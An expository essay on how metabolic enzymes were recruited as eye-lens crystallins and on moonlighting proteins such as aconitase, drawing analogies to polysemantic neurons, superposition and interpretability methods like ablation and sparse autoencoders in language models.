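# Lens crystallins, moonlighting proteins and polysemantic neurons

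## Genes, enzymes, neurons and features

Crystallins are the abundant proteins that make the eye's lens clear and able to bend light. Some are also enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein* (1987) identified ε-crystallin (epsilon-crystallin), a prominent lens protein in many birds and crocodiles, as lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that cells use in breaking down sugar. The lens protein is still an active enzyme, and the duck's lens contains far more of it than the reaction requires.

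Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, also contain parts with more than one use. A polysemantic neuron, for instance, is a unit that responds to several apparently unrelated properties of a text. The duck's lens therefore raises a question about how training might give a model a goal, roughly an internal standard used to select actions that serve it. Training might build a new part to carry the goal, or it might reuse a part that already has another job, which that part might or might not keep doing.

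### How a gene specifies a protein

A gene is a stretch of DNA whose sequence of chemical letters usually specifies a protein. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA. A ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, reads this RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid to a growing chain for each triplet, or codon. The chain folds into a shape that depends on the order of its amino acids, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. The human gene for αA-crystallin has 173 codons, so the protein has 173 amino acids. *The human crystallin gene families* (Wistow, 2012) lists three mutations that each replace one amino acid on the surface of this protein. All three cause cataract, a clouding of the lens.

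Many genes are split into pieces. The cell cuts the intervening stretches out of the RNA copy and splices the remaining pieces together. Splicing the RNA in different ways can produce different proteins from one gene. Many rodents make a second, longer αA-crystallin this way. The two chains differ, so this is not one protein doing two jobs.

A duck's lens contains a large amount of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Every cell of the duck carries the gene for this enzyme, but the amount a cell makes depends on regulatory DNA, which does not code for protein and is often close to the gene. Proteins called transcription factors bind to this DNA and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies the gene. Tissues differ in their transcription factors, so the same gene can be almost inactive in one tissue and highly active in another. Wistow describes how, in many crystallin genes, the promoter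 (the regulatory region around the start of a gene) has binding sites for factors that the lens needs to develop, such as Pax6. The guinea pig's gene for ζ-crystallin, another enzyme, has an additional promoter that relies on Pax6 and drives production specifically in the lens.

Whether a protein counts as a crystallin thus depends partly on how much of it the lens contains. Many marsupials have a lens protein called μ-crystallin. Humans have the same gene and use it in the retina and the inner ear, but the human lens makes too little of the protein for it to count as a crystallin there. The enzyme α-enolase is quite abundant in the human lens but still doesn't qualify, by a test that Wistow admits is "rather subjective".

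### Enzymes and the needs of the lens

An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The reaction happens at the active site, usually a pocket or cleft where a few amino acids hold the starting molecule in place and help to break or form its bonds. Most of the enzyme takes no direct part in the reaction.

Another bird crystallin, δ-crystallin, is a close relative of argininosuccinate lyase, an enzyme that splits argininosuccinate into arginine and fumarate. Four chains join to make the complete protein, and each active site lies in a cleft between three of them, according to *Lys-315 at the Interfaces of Diagonal Subunits of δ-Crystallin*. Ducks make two versions of the chain, which share 94% of their amino acids. *Structural studies of duck delta 1 and delta 2 crystallin* (2001) reports that only the δ2 version catalyses the reaction. Evidently, a protein can lose its enzymatic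 activity and still work as a lens protein.

The lens needs a high refractive index to bend light, and it gets one from a high concentration of protein. *In the Beginning* gives 200–400 milligrams per millilitre for the human lens and more than 1,000 for fish lenses. Posner (2026) explains in *Contributions of aquatic organisms to understanding the vertebrate ocular lens* that fish need the extra protein because the cornea, which does most of the focusing in air, bends almost no light under water. Wistow (1995), in *Molecular Biology and Evolution of Crystallins*, writes that protein can make up 60% or more of the wet weight of dense lenses, such as those of fish, rodents and squid, and less than half that in the softer lenses of many land animals that are active by day, particularly birds.

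All this protein has to stay in solution, where a dense but even arrangement of molecules lets light through. If the proteins form clumps that approach the wavelength of visible light in size, the clumps scatter light before it reaches the retina. *The Functional Significance of High Cysteine Content in Eye Lens γ-Crystallins* (Serebryany, Martin and Takahashi, 2024) describes cataract as the result. Crystals would be just as bad. PDB-101's *Molecule of the Month*, an educational series on protein structures, explains that the lens avoids crystals by mixing several kinds of crystallin into a uniform, glassy solution.

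The proteins also have to last. As a lens fibre cell matures, it loses its nucleus, mitochondria and other internal structures, so it can no longer make new protein. Proteins made in the embryo are still at the centre of the lens in old age. Some crystallins are very tough as a result. Human γD-crystallin stays folded in a saturated solution of urea, a chemical that unfolds most proteins, and it withstands temperatures up to about 80 °C.

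So lens proteins must be soluble, stable and abundant, and none of these properties depends on a particular chemical reaction. An enzyme that already has the right physical properties can serve as a crystallin without being redesigned. Solubility alone may not be enough, though. Serebryany and colleagues note that human γ-crystallins have about four arginines for every lysine, while human proteins in general have roughly equal numbers. They take this unusual composition as a sign of strong selection for conditions in the lens.

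### What a neuron computes

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Its neurons borrow their name from brain cells but do simple arithmetic. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero:

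*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the constant and *a* is the neuron's activation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. A neuron's contribution to that result is its activation multiplied by its output weights. An active neuron therefore shifts the list in a fixed direction, and a larger activation shifts it further. Every later layer can use the change. To know what a neuron does, one has to look at both the inputs that activate it and the later computations that its output alters.

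### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In the simplest model of how this works, the list of activations is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and each feature has its own direction in that space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations **h** as a weighted sum of the directions **d**, where *f* is the strength of each feature:

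**h** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and adding the products. For example, in a two-dimensional space, suppose "French" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0.6, 0.8). An English sentence about a dog, with a dog strength of 2, gives the activations (1.2, 1.6). Reading along the dog direction gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, the correct strength. Reading along the French direction gives 1.2, although the sentence contains no French.

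This error, called interference, comes from the overlap between the two directions. Directions at right angles do not interfere, but a space has room for only as many of them as it has dimensions. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

A neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't interfere with each other. If each number in the example is the activation of one neuron, then the first neuron responds to both French and dogs. Moving the French direction to (0.8, −0.6) puts it at right angles to the dog direction and removes the interference, but each feature still changes both neurons.

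### How training changes a network

Training starts from random weights and a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For each weight, a computer works out the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step downhill,

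new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

and repeats the procedure on fresh examples, a great many times.

Each training step adjusts the existing network rather than adding a finished part, and the slopes depend on what the network already contains. A weight that connects to a useful existing feature can have a steep slope from the start. If small changes to a weight would not affect the loss, its slope is zero and it does not change, unless the developers have added a rule that gradually shrinks all weights.

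Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights with a much smaller set of examples, which developers choose for a purpose such as answering questions politely. In reinforcement learning, a variant of fine-tuning, the model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small number of new ones. In every version, the model already has a large stock of features from pretraining when fine-tuning begins, and a new behaviour could draw on any of them.

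### Ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders

Ablation and steering are standard ways to find out what the parts of a network do. In ablation, researchers remove a part and measure what changes. They can set a neuron's activation to zero or to its average value, or subtract the component of the activations along a particular direction. In steering, they choose a direction **v** and a strength α, replace the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, and let the model continue. If adding the "French" direction makes a model switch from English to French, that direction can influence the language of the output. But the model may not ordinarily use it that way, since a large enough α can create activations that no normal text would produce.

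Both methods need a direction to work on, and a sparse autoencoder is one tool for finding candidates. It is a second network that learns to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder converts the activations into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of too many directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

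The entries in such a dictionary are estimates and can mislead. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder may split one feature into several entries. They also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A neat description of an entry is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. In the survey, they grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, so it supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

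### Effects and functions

Even a convincing intervention doesn't establish which of a part's effects are its functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, because ancestors with better pumps left more descendants. On the selected-effects account in philosophy of biology, a function is an effect that helps explain in this way why the part exists. Other philosophers use the word more loosely, for any contribution a part makes to some ability of the whole. The stricter sense is more useful for studying reuse, because in the looser sense nearly every protein and neuron has many functions, and having two would be unremarkable.

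The duck's lactate dehydrogenase plausibly has two functions even in the strict sense. It helps the lens to focus and catalyses a reaction in other tissues, and both effects help to explain why ducks still have the protein in its present form and amounts. The enzyme also binds NADH, a small molecule that absorbs ultraviolet light. In the 1995 book, Wistow suggests that such crystallins could serve as ultraviolet filters. Binding NADH is an effect of the enzyme, but it is a function only if birds did better because of it, which requires separate evidence.

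For a network, training takes the place of natural selection. An effect of a neuron is a function if it lowered the loss and so helps explain why gradient descent built or kept the weights that produce it. If a neuron responds to legal documents and to recipes, and ablating it makes the model worse at both, the ablation establishes two effects in the finished model. To show that both are functions, researchers would want evidence from training. They could compare saved copies of the model from different stages, or retrain it without recipes and see whether a similar neuron still appears. Retraining takes far more compute than an ablation.

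Fine-tuning makes the distinction matter more. Pretraining may have kept a feature because of one effect, and fine-tuning may then strengthen it because of another. If nothing in the fine-tuning data rewards the first effect, that effect may remain only because training has not yet removed it. An ablation soon after fine-tuning would show both effects, but not whether further training would preserve the older one.

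## How a metabolic enzyme becomes a lens protein

Some animals reuse an enzyme in the lens while their relatives do not, and comparing them shows much about how the reuse begins. The research grew out of efforts to catalogue lens proteins. Piatigorsky (1998), in *Gene Sharing in Lens and Cornea*, recalls that biologists generally thought crystallins were inert structural proteins, specialised for the lens. Biologists who held that view had little reason to look for enzymes among them.

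### Matches in the sequence databases

The known crystallins fitted this view badly. Essentially all vertebrate lenses contain α-crystallins and members of the β/γ family, but birds and reptiles also have δ-crystallin, and researchers found traces of it outside the lens. They then found other abundant proteins in the lenses of frogs, turtles and lampreys. *ε-Crystallin, a novel avian and reptilian eye lens protein* (Stapel, Zweers and colleagues, 1985) described another, which made up about 10% of the soluble protein in the lenses of Peking ducks. Antibody tests showed no relationship between it and the α-, β-, γ- or δ-crystallins. It was hard to see why so many unrelated proteins would suit one highly specialised job.

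In 1982, Ingolia and Craig noticed that α-crystallins resemble the small heat shock proteins of fruit flies. Cells make heat shock proteins in response to heat and other stress, and the small ones help keep damaged proteins from clumping. α-Crystallin therefore seemed to descend from a protein that originally had a function outside the lens.

In *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein* (1987), Wistow, Mulders and de Jong identified ε-crystallin as LDH-B4, the form of lactate dehydrogenase in heart muscle, which consists of four identical B chains. According to Wistow's *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* (1995), the available stretches of sequence from the duck's heart enzyme and its lens protein were identical except at two asparagines, where the lens protein had undergone a chemical change that comes with age.

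In the same year Wistow and Piatigorsky reported three more matches: δ-crystallin with argininosuccinate lyase, the turtle's τ-crystallin with the sugar-processing enzyme α-enolase, and the squid's S-crystallin with glutathione S-transferase, which helps to detoxify harmful compounds. The δ-crystallin match could have been found sooner, because the yeast lyase's sequence appeared at about the same time as the first chicken δ-crystallin sequences, but nobody compared them. The similarity was noticed only after the human lyase's sequence had been added to a database.

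### One gene or two

The enzyme and the lens protein could match closely even if separate genes make them, because an ancestor might have duplicated the enzyme's gene, leaving one copy for the enzyme and one for the lens. Researchers checked for a second gene with Southern blots. They cut an animal's DNA at particular sequences, sorted the fragments by length, and added a labelled piece of the gene, which sticks to any fragment with a similar sequence. From the pattern of labelled fragments, they could estimate how many similar genes the animal had.

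In *Molecular Evolution of Eye Lens Proteins*, Hendriks (1989) reports that a single duck gene encodes both the heart enzyme and the lens protein ε-crystallin, and that chemical changes to the protein in the lens appear to have little effect on its activity. Chickens also have a single copy of this gene, but no detectable ε-crystallin.

Piatigorsky, O'Brien and colleagues studied δ-crystallin in 1988 using Southern blots and measurements of enzyme activity. They probed DNA with pieces of the human lyase gene and of the chicken δ-crystallin genes. The chicken's two δ-crystallin genes were the only lyase-like sequences in its DNA, so it had no separate gene for an ordinary lyase. Of the two, δ2 corresponded to the human lyase gene.

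Duck lenses have much more lyase activity than chicken lenses. Lenses from chicken embryos had more activity than the chicken's other tissues, but very little compared with the purified human enzyme, even though δ-crystallin makes up most of their protein. Crude extract of duck lens had a quarter of the purified human enzyme's activity, according to Wistow's 1995 chapter. If that comparison is by weight, and the duck enzyme works about as fast as the human one, then roughly a quarter of the soluble protein in a duck's lens is active lyase. Ducks have more activity because they make large amounts of the active δ2 chain in the lens, while chickens rely on the inactive δ1 chain. Piatigorsky and his colleagues introduced the term "gene sharing" for the use of one gene's product as both an enzyme and a lens protein.

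Other methods supported the same conclusion. Chang and Lee measured the reaction directly by tracking one product, fumarate, which absorbs ultraviolet light at 240 nanometres. They also stained the proteins in a gel for enzyme activity, and duck δ-crystallin tested positive while chicken δ-crystallin did not. *Structure of the rat argininosuccinate lyase gene* (1989) reported that introns, the stretches the cell cuts out of the RNA, interrupt the protein-coding parts of the rat gene and the chicken δ-crystallin genes at corresponding positions. Unrelated genes would be very unlikely to share this arrangement, so it is good evidence that these genes descend from one lyase gene.

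Wistow, Lietman and colleagues (1988), in *Tau-crystallin/alpha-enolase*, reported another case of gene sharing. A probe made from duck lens RNA and a probe for human α-enolase both bound to the same single fragment of duck DNA. The embryonic lens contained about 25 times as much messenger RNA from this gene as the liver.

Purified turtle τ-crystallin still had 6.9 units of enolase activity per milligram, compared with 35 for a commercial preparation of the enzyme from rabbit muscle. Duck lens extract had only 0.18 units, though this was four times the figure for cow lens, where τ-crystallin is not abundant. The researchers attributed the low activity to chemical ageing of the protein.

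### From a rare enzyme to an abundant one

Recruitment starts with an enzyme that many tissues make in modest amounts, often because its gene has a "housekeeping" promoter, rich in the DNA letters G and C, that keeps it active at a low level in most cells. In the simplest cases, the enzyme keeps its original role throughout recruitment. The duck's heart, for example, still needs lactate dehydrogenase, which also serves as a crystallin in the duck's lens.

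Next, a change raises the amount of the enzyme in the lens. In every case known at the time of Wistow's chapter, lens cells did this by copying the gene into RNA more often. In principle the lens could also break the protein down more slowly or make more protein from each RNA copy, but Wistow found no example of either.

The regulatory DNA shows several ways this came about. Most enzyme-crystallin genes have a TATA box, a short sequence that fixes where copying starts, while the same genes in animals that do not use the enzyme as a crystallin usually lack one. The duck's lactate dehydrogenase gene, however, became highly active in the lens without a TATA box. In the guinea pig's ζ-crystallin gene, the additional lens promoter lies in what was once the first intron, between two matching nine-letter repeats, which are consistent with a mobile piece of DNA having inserted itself there. The llama's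 gene also has a lens promoter in the first intron, close to but not at the same position, and the two promoters have little sequence in common. Wistow thinks they were probably inserted independently but does not rule out a shared origin.

A new promoter or binding site works in the lens because the lens already contains transcription factors that recognise it, such as Pax6 and SOX2. A gene that gains such sites comes under the control of an existing developmental programme. *Gene Sharing, Lens Crystallins and Speculations on an Eye/Ear Evolutionary Relationship* (Piatigorsky, 2003) reports that similar regulatory sequences and factors, including Pax6, control crystallin genes in vertebrates and molluscs. Box jellyfish have no Pax6 but appear to use a related gene, PaxB.

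Some enzymes may have needed only small genetic changes to become lens proteins. Wistow suggests that minor changes to the promoter could have been enough for μ-crystallin, because its gene is also active in the retina, which shares some transcription factors with the lens, including Pax6.

As production rises, the protein builds up in the fibre cells. In 1993, Kim and Wistow tested whether a large excess of an active enzyme would upset the cell's chemistry by giving mice the duck's α-enolase gene. The amount of α-enolase in the mouse lens rose about sevenfold, close to the level of some individual β-crystallins, without serious harm. This showed that a lens can tolerate a big increase in one step, but the experiment did not reproduce a change specific to the lens, because other tissues made more enolase too.

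The enzyme's amino acid sequence does not have to change first, because a mutation in regulatory DNA can make the lens produce more of the enzyme without altering it. If the existing enzyme is soluble and durable enough, the extra protein contributes to the lens as soon as it appears. A mutation in the coding sequence would do much less at this stage. It would alter the enzyme in every tissue that uses it, but the lens would still have too little of the protein to matter.

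If the new lens helps animals see better or stays clear for longer, selection can spread the regulatory change. Further mutations may then raise production of the protein or adapt it to the lens. Piatigorsky notes that both δ-crystallin chains in the duck have changed to become more stable to heat. If the extra protein makes no difference to survival, the regulatory change can still spread by chance.

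### What the chicken lens makes

RNA sequencing can now track all the crystallin genes at once. In *Patterns of Crystallin Gene Expression in Differentiation State Specific Regions*, Ma, Chauss and colleagues (2022) took two sets of 100 lenses from 13-day-old chicken embryos and cut each lens into four zones: the central epithelium (the layer of younger cells at the front), the epithelium at the lens's equator, the outer fibres and the central fibres. δ1-crystallin and the crystallins common to all vertebrates made up 47% of the RNA transcripts in the central epithelium and 89% in the fibres.

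δ1 was the predominant crystallin, and its RNA increased dramatically as epithelial cells turned into fibres. RNA for the active δ2 chain followed the same pattern at a lower level, as did RNA for three of the β- and γ-crystallins. The shared pattern agrees with earlier experiments that Piatigorsky reviews, in which the third intron of each chicken δ-crystallin gene contained an enhancer, a regulatory sequence that increases copying, and both enhancers worked specifically in lens cells. α-Enolase went the other way and was more active in the epithelium than in the fibres.

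The sequencing gives less evidence about which factors control the δ-crystallin genes. Their expression rose together with that of four regulatory genes, *YBX1*, *YBX3*, *PNRC1* and *BASP1*, while Pax6 varied with a different group. That does not rule out Pax6, since a gene may depend on a factor whose own level hardly changes. The correlations also come from only four zones, and many genes for ordinary ribosomal proteins followed the same pattern as δ-crystallin. Ma and colleagues treat the four regulatory genes as candidates for further experiments, which seems right.

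### How much protein it takes to bend light

Light bends where it passes between materials with different refractive indices. The index of a protein solution rises almost in proportion to the concentration of protein:

*n* ≈ *n*₀ + *k* × *c*

Here *n*₀ is the index of the liquid without the protein, *c* is the concentration in grams per millilitre, and *k* is the increase in index for each gram per millilitre. For most proteins *k* is close to 0.19. Pure water has an index of 1.333 in yellow light. A better baseline for the eye is 1.336, the index of the salty fluid around the lens. A lens with 300 milligrams of protein per millilitre then has

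*n* ≈ 1.336 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 1.393.

Starting from pure water would give a refractive index of 1.390, so the choice of baseline hardly changes the total. The lens focuses light because its index differs from that of the surrounding fluid, here by 0.057, and nearly all of that difference comes from protein.

The same formula gives an idea of how the refractive index varies among animals. A typical bird lens is about 20% protein by weight. If each gram of protein takes up 0.73 millilitres, that is about 210 milligrams per millilitre, which gives an index of 1.376. A squid lens can be 70% protein, or about 860 milligrams per millilitre, which gives an index of 1.50. These are averages, and the formula is only approximate at such high concentrations. Lenses have more protein at the centre than at the edge, and the resulting index gradient does much of the focusing.

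An enzyme must become very abundant to count as a crystallin because at ordinary concentrations it barely changes the refractive index. At 10% of the protein in a bird lens, ε-crystallin reaches about 21 milligrams per millilitre and adds 0.004 to the index, a tenth of the total effect of protein. In the lens of Anna's hummingbird, where it exceeds 40% of the soluble protein, it would add about 0.016. An enzyme at a more ordinary 0.1 milligrams per millilitre would add 0.00002.

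Because *k* varies little from one protein to another, replacing one crystallin with the same mass of another barely changes the refractive index. The need for a high index therefore explains why a lens contains so much protein, but not why that protein should be lactate dehydrogenase.

### The range of enzyme crystallins

The figures in the table come from Wistow's chapter, Piatigorsky, Hendriks, Ma and colleagues, and Wistow's 2012 review of the human genes. Percentages are shares of lens protein, usually soluble protein.

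| Crystallin | Related enzyme or other protein | Animals and share of lens protein | Does the old use continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | lactate dehydrogenase B | many birds, crocodiles; often 10–25%, over 40% in Anna's hummingbird | yes |
| δ | argininosuccinate lyase | reptiles and nearly all birds; 60–70% in chicken embryos | yes, through the δ2 chain |
| τ | α-enolase | lampreys (13%), turtles (about 10%), some fish and birds | yes, with reduced activity in the lens |
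| π | glyceraldehyde 3-phosphate dehydrogenase | day-active *Phelsuma* geckos | apparently |
| ρ | aldo-keto reductase family | *Rana* frogs | uncertain |
| ζ | quinone oxidoreductase | guinea pigs (7–10%) and some relatives; camels, llamas | yes |
| η | retinaldehyde dehydrogenase | elephant shrews; 10–25% | yes |
| λ | relative of hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenases | rabbits, hares; 8% | other tissues make a little of the protein |
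| μ | relative of bacterial ornithine cyclodeaminase | kangaroos and some other marsupials; up to 25% | other tissues make the protein |
| S | glutathione S-transferase | squid, octopus, cuttlefish; most of the lens | mostly lost in the crystallins |
| Ω | aldehyde dehydrogenase family | octopus (minor), scallops (major) | no activity found in the octopus crystallin |
| α | small heat shock proteins (not enzymes) | nearly all vertebrates; up to 50% in some mammals | yes |
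| BHMT | betaine-homocysteine methyltransferase | developing human lens | yes |

Some human crystallins also have other functions. αB-crystallin still works as a heat shock protein, and is made in muscle and other tissues as well as in the lens. Betaine-homocysteine methyltransferase, an enzyme that helps make the amino acid methionine, serves as a crystallin in the developing human lens.

The table probably over-represents well-known enzymes. Wistow points out that researchers could recognise the first enzyme crystallins because those enzymes were already in the databases. A protein without a known relative is harder to classify. The main crystallins of box jellyfish, for example, had no obvious match when researchers first sequenced them, and their ancestors may or may not have been enzymes.

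### Why enzymes?

The reactions these enzymes catalyse are probably not why they became lens proteins. A bird's lens does not need large amounts of lyase activity, the chicken lens does without most of it, and turtle τ-crystallin works in the lens with much less activity. α-Crystallins may be a partial exception, because they keep other proteins from clumping, which is useful in a tissue that must stay clear for life. Mice without αA-crystallin develop cataracts, and their lens fibres contain clumps of αB-crystallin. A protein's old function can therefore be part of its value to the lens, but nobody has shown this for most of the enzymes.

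Softer lenses are a more plausible benefit. γ-Crystallins pack tightly and make the lens hard, which suits a fish. On land, the lens does less of the focusing, and a soft lens can change shape to focus at different distances. Wistow proposes that δ-crystallin first diluted the γ-crystallins of early reptiles and later replaced most of them in birds. In one species of elephant shrew, η-crystallin seems to have displaced γ-crystallins in a similar way, though only one old animal was available for study. A softer lens would explain why a new bulk protein was added, but many proteins could have had this effect, so the choice of an enzyme needs further explanation.

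Availability explains much of why enzymes become lens proteins. Ordinary cells contain so much soluble enzyme that a protein picked at random from their abundant ones would often be an enzyme. Some enzymes also start close to the level a lens protein needs. α-Enolase makes up 9% of the protein in the lens epithelium of adult chickens and 12% in ducks, although it is much scarcer in the fibres. The aldehyde dehydrogenases have repeatedly become abundant in transparent tissues, including the lenses of elephant shrews and scallops, the light-producing organ of some squid, and the corneas of many mammals. In cattle, one member of the family makes up 20–40% of the soluble protein in the cornea. This repetition suggests that some proteins are much easier to reuse than others.

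Stability is part of the same explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hendriks cites reports from the early 1960s that lactate dehydrogenase B is unusually resistant to heat in birds and higher reptiles. But Berr, Wassenberg and colleagues (2000), in *epsilon-crystallin from duck eye lens*, found that the duck's protein, a group of four chains, splits into pairs more readily than other vertebrate lactate dehydrogenases do. This may matter little in the lens, where the protein is highly concentrated. By an estimate from their dissociation constant, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, about 98% of the protein would remain in groups of four at 21 milligrams per millilitre. Wistow had great difficulty keeping another crystallin, μ-crystallin, dissolved after extracting it from the lens, so a crystallin need not be exceptionally soluble on its own.

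Another proposal is that the enzymes protect the eye through the small molecules they bind. Wistow suggested that ε-crystallin, which binds NADH, acts as an ultraviolet filter. NADH absorbs most strongly at around 340 nanometres. Birds can see near-ultraviolet light, and their cone cells for it are most sensitive at about 370 nanometres, so glare at these wavelengths could trouble a bird that hunts insects against a bright sky or looks down through water for fish. Wistow found ε-crystallin mostly in birds that feed in these ways, such as herons, gannets, gulls, swifts and hummingbirds. Sparrows, chickens, owls and penguins lack it. Geckos show a similar pattern, with special crystallins in two day-active groups and none detected in nocturnal species.

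The physics is at least plausible. At 21 milligrams per millilitre, ε-crystallin would provide about 0.55 millimoles of chains per litre, each able to hold one NADH. If every site were full, the NADH would absorb a little over half of the light at 340 nanometres in each millimetre of lens. In 1995, Wistow had no direct evidence that bird lenses hold that much NADH. A 1990 study that his chapter cites provides some indirect support. Rao and Zigler found extremely high levels of the related molecule NADPH in guinea pig lenses, correlated with the amount of ζ-crystallin.

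This kind of protection cannot explain all the enzyme crystallins. α-Enolase and argininosuccinate lyase do not use NADH or NADPH, and η-crystallin prefers NAD⁺, which does not absorb at 340 nanometres. The comparison among birds is also weaker than it looks. Related species, such as gulls, inherit both their crystallins and their ways of hunting, so they are not independent tests.

Chance probably helped determine which protein many lineages recruited. The chimney swift has no detectable δ-crystallin, while the barn swallow, which hunts in much the same way, has plenty. Guinea pigs have abundant ζ-crystallin, but the related coypu does not. Wistow concludes that the choice of protein is at least partly neutral, meaning several proteins would have served the animal about equally well.

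Which enzyme first became abundant in the lens may have been largely an accident of regulation, but chance is a less convincing explanation for why it stayed. Crocodiles and birds both have ε-crystallin, so its use in the lens probably goes back to their common ancestor, which was also an ancestor of the dinosaurs. Some birds have since lost it, so evolution can reverse the change. Yet it has remained abundant in many other lineages for all that time, which points to selection, and Wistow infers that it must benefit them.

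## How one protein does two jobs, and what happens when they conflict

The duck has one gene for the lactate dehydrogenase in its heart and in its lens, so a mutation that alters the protein alters it in both places. Selection has to keep a single sequence good enough for both jobs. Enzyme crystallins were among the first proteins that biologists noticed had two jobs. Biologists have since found several hundred others, most of which have nothing to do with eyes.

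### What counts as moonlighting

Constance Jeffery, a biochemist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, introduced the term "moonlighting" in 1999, by analogy with people who hold a second job. She defined a moonlighting protein as a single chain with two or more functions. Each function must be biochemical or biophysical and must matter in the living organism. *What are moonlighting proteins?* excludes functions that come from gene fusions, splice variants or pleiotropic effects. *Moonlighting proteins* (2009) also excludes families of related proteins and promiscuous enzyme activities. *Protein moonlighting* (Jeffery, 2017) excludes cases where the cell cuts one chain into several fragments with different functions.

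Most of these exclusions ensure that a single chain does both jobs. Two fused genes produce one long chain with two parts, and each part may just keep doing its original job. Splice variants, such as the two forms of αA-crystallin in rodents, are different chains, and so are the members of a protein family. By this rule, the duck's δ2-crystallin moonlights, because the same chain is both an enzyme and a lens protein, but its inactive relative δ1 does not.

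Promiscuity is the ability of an enzyme's active site to catalyse side reactions. Glutathione S-transferase, for example, protects animals by attaching a small molecule, glutathione, to harmful compounds. Researchers often measure its activity with CDNB, a synthetic chemical to which the enzyme also attaches glutathione. This reaction uses the same pocket and much the same chemistry as the natural ones, so it is not a separate job. Lactate dehydrogenase does have a second job in the duck's lens, where the whole protein contributes to the refractive index and the active site plays no special part.

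Pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. Without treatment, people who lack a working enzyme for converting the amino acid phenylalanine into tyrosine can develop severe learning disabilities, and often have unusually pale skin and hair. The gene affects both the brain and the skin, but all the symptoms follow from the failure of one reaction. A gene for a moonlighting protein will usually be pleiotropic too, but finding that a disabled gene causes two defects doesn't show that its protein had two functions.

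The database of moonlighting proteins described in *MoonProt* also excludes proteins that do the same thing in two places. An enzyme found somewhere unexpected may have another function there, but it may also just be catalysing its usual reaction.

### What selects the job

The type of cell largely determines which job a crystallin does, because only lens cells make enough of the protein to affect focusing. Many other moonlighting proteins can change jobs within a single cell.

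A protein can sometimes switch jobs just by moving to another part of the cell. Cytochrome c carries electrons inside mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. If damage lets it escape into the rest of the cell, it sets off programmed cell death. Cedano, Huerta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moonlighting Proteins* that the cell needs no separate damage detector, because cytochrome c outside the mitochondria is itself a sign of damage.

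Other proteins change jobs by changing how their chains assemble. Glyceraldehyde 3-phosphate dehydrogenase, the enzyme related to the π-crystallin of some geckos, helps break down sugar as a group of four chains. Under stress the group can split into single chains, which then enter the nucleus and influence which genes the cell copies into RNA. Peroxiredoxins normally destroy peroxides, using a reactive cysteine in the active site. When there is more peroxide than they can handle, the cysteine oxidises too far for the enzyme to work. This oxidation also makes the chains gather into large complexes that help keep other proteins from misfolding.

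A bound molecule can also determine which job a protein does. The enzyme hexokinase-1 sits on the outside of mitochondria and processes glucose. When it binds a sugar from bacterial cell walls, it detaches and then takes part in the immune response.

Cedano and colleagues looked for a more general mechanism in fold-switching proteins, which rearrange part of their internal structure in response to a signal. They report that 13 of 186 human moonlighting proteins (7%) switch folds, compared with 0.26% of other human proteins. But three of the 13 they list come from bacteria, so the human figure should be closer to 5%. Even the corrected comparison probably exaggerates the link between fold switching and moonlighting, because researchers are more likely to discover both a second fold and a second function in a heavily studied protein.

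Assembly seems to matter less over evolutionary time than the examples suggest. In *Structural variability of multifunctional proteins indicates frequent stochastic evolution of protein oligomers*, Abrusán and Zelezniak (2025) compared protein families with a known moonlighting member to families without one. If new functions usually required new assemblies, the number of chains in a complex should have changed more often in the moonlighting families, but they found no significant difference. They suggest that moonlighting mostly uses existing variation in assembly.

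### Aconitase and iron

Aconitase converts citrate into isocitrate. Its active site contains a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms, and one of the irons holds the citrate in place during the reaction. Human cells have two aconitases, from separate genes. One works in the mitochondria as part of the citric acid cycle, a central pathway for releasing energy from food. The moonlighting one works in the cytosol, the fluid surrounding the mitochondria.

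When iron runs short, the cytosolic enzyme loses its cluster and can no longer catalyse the reaction. It also opens up, exposing a surface that binds to a particular hairpin in certain messenger RNAs.

The effect on each RNA depends on where the hairpin is. The messenger RNA for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, has a hairpin before the coding region. When aconitase binds there, it keeps the ribosome from starting, so the cell makes less ferritin and stores less iron. The messenger RNA for the transferrin receptor, which brings iron into the cell, has its hairpins after the coding region. Aconitase bound there protects the RNA from breakdown, so the cell makes more of the receptor. Both changes increase the iron available to the cell. When iron becomes plentiful again, the cluster re-forms, the protein closes around it and releases the RNA, and the enzyme activity returns.

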